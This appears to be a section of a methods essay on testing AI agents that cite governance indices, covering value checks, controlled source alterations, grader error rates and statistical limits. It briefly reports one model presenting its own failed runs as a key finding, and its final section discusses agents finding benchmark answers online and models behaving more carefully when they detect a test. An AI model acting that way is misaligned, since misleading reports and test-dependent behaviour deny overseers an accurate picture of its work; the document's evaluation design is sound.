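The value check has to be stricter than the one in *NumTrace*, which ignores factors of 1,000 and doesn't compare signs with the reference answer. Those allowances make sense for company accounts, where a payment may appear as a negative number, but a WGI test has to catch missing minus signs. A brief can state the WGI edition once for all figures and put the margins of error in a table. A general warning that governance scores are uncertain gets no credit, because crediting it would reward excessive hedging.

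The answer key needs as much care as the checks. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from a frozen set of documents, so that later filings couldn't change the correct answers. A governance test should likewise store a copy of each index edition. Zhu and colleagues also wrote down 216 rules that affect the answers, 194 of which were their own choices rather than requirements of the filing system. When an independent programmer reapplied the rules, 443 of 444 sampled values came out the same. This shows that the rules are clear, though other reasonable rules would have produced some different answers.

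A governance test would need such rules too. If an official asks for "the corruption score", the tester has to decide whether the CPI is acceptable and whether asking the official to clarify counts as a good answer (it probably should). Publishing the rules lets others disagree with them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

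The test should include some questions that have no answer. *NumTrace* includes 16 questions about tables that are missing from the documents provided. A test on governance indices could ask for Country A's overall WGI score, which the World Bank doesn't publish, or for the change in its CPI score since 2008, a comparison the publisher rules out. An agent that answers either question with a number fails, even if its source looks good.

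### Four controlled changes

The eight checks show what is wrong with a figure but often not why. To find the cause, a tester can change one thing in the agent's input and leave the rest alone.

| Change | Faithful response | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a score in the supplied source | Report the altered score, or point out a conflict | Reading the source, as opposed to recall |
| Supply the old and new WGI editions together | Use the new edition and name it | Choosing an edition, as opposed to finding one |
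| Hide or show the margin | Show it if available, and otherwise fetch it or say it is missing | Leaving the margin out, as opposed to never receiving it |
| Widen the margin | Soften the conclusion | Whether the margin affects the argument |

Suppose the World Bank gives a real country a score of 0.40, and the tester changes it to 0.70 in the agent's copy. An agent that reads the copy will report 0.70. If it reports 0.40, it has probably used its memory. The tester should first ask for the score without providing a source, because if the model can't recall 0.40, copying 0.70 shows little about how it handles a conflict between its memory and a source. The agent also must not have web access, or it might find the real score and rightly prefer it.

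Solatorio cites a medical version of this test by Wu and colleagues, in which a model received an altered drug dosage and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Noticing a strange dosage is useful, so the grader should give credit when a model points out a conflict and mark a failure when it changes the number without telling the reader.

To test how an agent handles a change of editions, the tester could supply the old edition alone, the new one alone, and both together in each order. An agent that picks whichever comes first is choosing by position rather than by edition. If an agent chooses correctly in this test but reports old scores in ordinary use, the fault is more likely in its search. *NumTrace* has a related difficulty in its amended filings. Some amendments replace the earlier figures and others add to them, so an agent that always takes the latest document will sometimes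 be wrong.

The test can put the margin of error in the same record as the score, put it in a separate series that takes a second request, or leave it out. If the agent reports the margin only when it is in the same record as the score, the developer should change the tool before changing the model. Leaving the margin out also tests whether the agent makes one up. Singha Roy and colleagues used a similar approach when they supplied full documents and better instructions separately and together. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise kept the abstracts the same and varied the prompt.

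To widen the margin of error, the tester keeps Country A at 0.40 and Country B at 0.10 and changes only the standard errors. If the errors are independent, the right conclusion changes as follows.

| Standard error of each score | Chance that A is ahead | Conclusion that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98% | A is ahead of B. |
| 0.30 | 76% | A is probably ahead of B. |
| 0.60 | 64% | A and B are too close to separate. |

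An agent that writes "A is ahead" in all three cases is ignoring the margin, even if it prints the margin correctly. An agent that hedges in all three is being cautious whether or not the margin warrants it. Each case needs a new conversation, since an agent that saw all three together could guess what the tester wanted. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali similarly varied the stated correlation between reports and measured whether the models' conclusions changed by the right amount.

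Every version of the test should use the same countries and requests. Chaganti ran all eight versions of an experiment on the same 63 tasks, so that a few unusually hard tasks couldn't make one version look worse than another.

### A brief with one good figure in ten

The next table scores an invented brief with ten WGI figures. Unless the table lists a problem, each figure has the right edition, margin of error and link.

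| Figure in the brief | Problem | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, 2024: 0.40 | None | None |
| Country B, 2024: 0.10, "behind Country A" | No margin, and the gap is too small for the wording | Margin, comparison |
| Country C, 2024: –0.20 | This is the score for 2019 | Year, citation |
| Country D, 2024: 0.62 | This is Country E's score | Country, citation |
| Country A, 2023: 0.25, "so A has improved" | This score is from before the 2025 recalculation | Edition, comparison |
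| Country A, 2024: "percentile rank of 56.7" | This is the 0–100 score, not a rank | Unit, citation |
| Country B, 2019: 0.15 | The link goes to the WGI home page | Citation |
| Country C, 2023: –0.25 | No margin | Margin |
| Country F, 2024: 1.60, "ahead of Country A" | No margin, though the comparison is valid | Margin |
| Country G, 2024: 0.74 | The source has 0.47 | Value, citation |

Nine of the ten values match a number in the source, so a test that compared only digits would score this brief at 90 percent. The unit, country, year and edition are each right for nine figures. Seven figures have their margin, five have a link that supports them, and one of the three comparisons is valid. The brief passes 58 of 73 checks, or 79 percent. But only one of the ten figures, Country A's score for 2024, passes every check that applies to it, so it is the only one an official could safely copy.

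The 79 percent average is misleading because the errors are spread across different figures. If all 15 failures had been in three or four figures, the average would have been the same, but most of the brief would have been usable. The average also treats all failures alike. Country F's missing margin hardly matters, since F is far ahead of A, while giving Country D another country's score could reverse a recommendation. Some mistakes also count twice, such as the wrong year for Country C, which also means that the linked page doesn't support the sentence.

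A tester should therefore publish the pass rate for each check and the share of figures that pass all of them. The share of briefs in which correcting the errors would change the conclusion is also useful. A person or a second model has to judge this, but it is closest to what the official cares about.

Averages can also hide which questions an agent gets wrong. Suppose an agent correctly reports every score for the latest year but only 40 percent of the scores for earlier years. On a test with 90 scores from the latest year and ten from earlier years, it would be 94 percent accurate. In a brief about trends, where half the scores are from earlier years, its accuracy would be 70 percent.

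### Why no errors in 100 figures isn't enough

Imagine that an agent now reports 100 figures and every one passes. Its true error rate could still be about 3 percent. If each figure had a 3 percent chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is 4.8 percent. That is unlikely but quite possible. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest error rate p that the result doesn't rule out comes from this equation:

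(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 0.0295

When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of figures checked gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. *DataSTORM*'s 50 queries without a substantive error are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent, even if the few unclear cases were all fine. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, a tester would need about 300 figures without an error. At an error rate of 3 percent, about one in four briefs with ten figures would contain at least one mistake.

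Errors in the same brief are rarely independent, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate further. An agent may choose an edition once and use it throughout a brief. In that case, if the 100 figures came from ten briefs, the tester has seen only ten choices of edition, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Testing one or two figures from each of many briefs gives much more information than testing every figure in a few.

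### How far to trust the grader

A program can do most of the eight checks once it knows which country, year and indicator a sentence refers to. Identifying these from ordinary prose is harder, and so is judging whether the margin supports the claim that "A has pulled ahead". Most testers would use a language model for these two tasks.

Automated graders and human annotators both make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues had two people label each of 50 sentences for citation errors. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two scored 0.71 with each other. A third person then settled their disagreements, and the automated grader scored 0.62 against the final labels. The categories are evidently hard to apply, and a better model wouldn't fix that part of the problem.

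Even a fairly good grader can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose it misses 20 percent of the real errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct figures. If 30 of 1,000 figures are wrong, it will flag 24 of them along with about 48 of the 970 correct ones. The measured error rate would be about 7 percent instead of 3, and two-thirds of the flagged figures would be fine. A tester who knows how often the grader errs can correct for this:

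true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0725 − 0.05)/0.75, or 3 percent. The result is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 6 percent instead of 5, and the grader still flagged 7.25 percent of figures, the true error rate would be 1.7 percent. To estimate the grader's error rates precisely enough, people would have to label a large sample by hand, including many figures that the grader passed.

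The choice of grader can also matter more than the choice of agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second automated judge reassess 30 papers written by AI research agents. It ranked the agents' makers in the same order as the benchmark's own judge but passed twice as many papers. That discrepancy might be acceptable to a developer who only wants to know which of two agents is better, but not to a ministry that wants to know how many of its figures will be wrong.

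Using a second grading model from a different developer is an easy precaution, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognize and prefer their own writing. Chaganti rescored every cited claim this way. Showing the model more of each source still helped, but the finding that claims were equally well supported whether or not the model had the right sources held only approximately. Chaganti also used different models to repair drafts and to grade them, so that no model assessed its own corrections.

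The grader's instructions should tell it not to use its own memory, as those in *CompareDR* do. The *CompareDR* instructions also have the grader judge separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the other evidence does. *Deep FinResearch Bench* shows the need for this with a report that correctly gave the price of a company takeover as $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. A grader that relied on its memory of the price might have accepted the citation too.

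### Hand grading against a professional standard

A brief could pass all the checks so far and still be one that no experienced analyst would send to a minister. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) is a good example of how to test for this. Hong gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, then graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two that top Epoch's own benchmark index, so a high rank on benchmarks doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

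According to Mantell and Stewart, each model in an earlier round of tests from October 2026 got 11 tasks, its own workspace, and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may have met mostly the easier criteria, and the 35 percent they missed included some that are essential to good work.

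One failure in that round closely resembles the misuse of an index. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22 percent figure was accurate, so checking the digits would not have revealed the problem. Someone who understood the experiment had to notice that the figure didn't measure the models' abilities.

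An experienced analyst could read each governance brief in full and decide whether it could go to the minister unchanged, needed minor corrections, or needed rewriting. The analyst shouldn't know whether a person or an agent wrote it. People should write some of the briefs, since nobody knows how often human analysts leave out the margin of error. Hand grading is slow and expensive, and with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a single lucky or unlucky result can noticeably change a model's average. It makes sense to run the automated checks on thousands of figures and grade only a few dozen complete briefs by hand.

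Epoch's method also helps evaluators decide when to stop checking a task. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A ministry could similarly let an agent fetch the latest scores unsupervised but have an analyst review every comparison.

### Leaked scores and suspected tests

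Governance scores are public, so a model may have learned them in training, and an agent may then pass a test by recalling scores instead of retrieving them. With the WGI, recall can also lower an agent's result, because much of what a model has learned predates the recalculation. Testers can address both problems by using altered scores.

The questions and answer key can leak too. Chaganti cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that agents with open web access get inflated scores because they find benchmark answers online during the test. A tester can prevent this with a fixed collection of documents and a private set of questions, but then the test no longer covers ordinary web search. A tester who allows open web search needs to log it, so that they can discard any run in which the agent opened a page about the test.

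Another approach is to use scores published after the model's training ended. Epoch's researchers did something similar with the video game Slay the Spire. Models know a lot about the game, which is almost ten years old, so the researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's. This suggests that its success didn't come only from prior knowledge, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the results aren't directly comparable. Comparing new index scores with old ones would have the same problem, because new scores are easier to find.

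A model that detects signs of a test may also respond more carefully than it would to an ordinary request, and the test would then understate its error rate. The changes described above could easily provide such signs, because officials rarely attach two contradictory editions of a dataset or refer to a country as "Country A". Testers should use real country names and the wording of actual requests, including vague ones, and mix the altered cases with many normal ones.

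They could also phrase the same request once as a benchmark question and once as an email from a busy official. If the agent includes the margin of error much more often in the first version, its test results probably don't describe its everyday work. It also helps to check the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test, although a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The most direct safeguard is to apply the same eight checks to a random sample of briefs that officials have already received, because the agent can no longer change how it wrote them.
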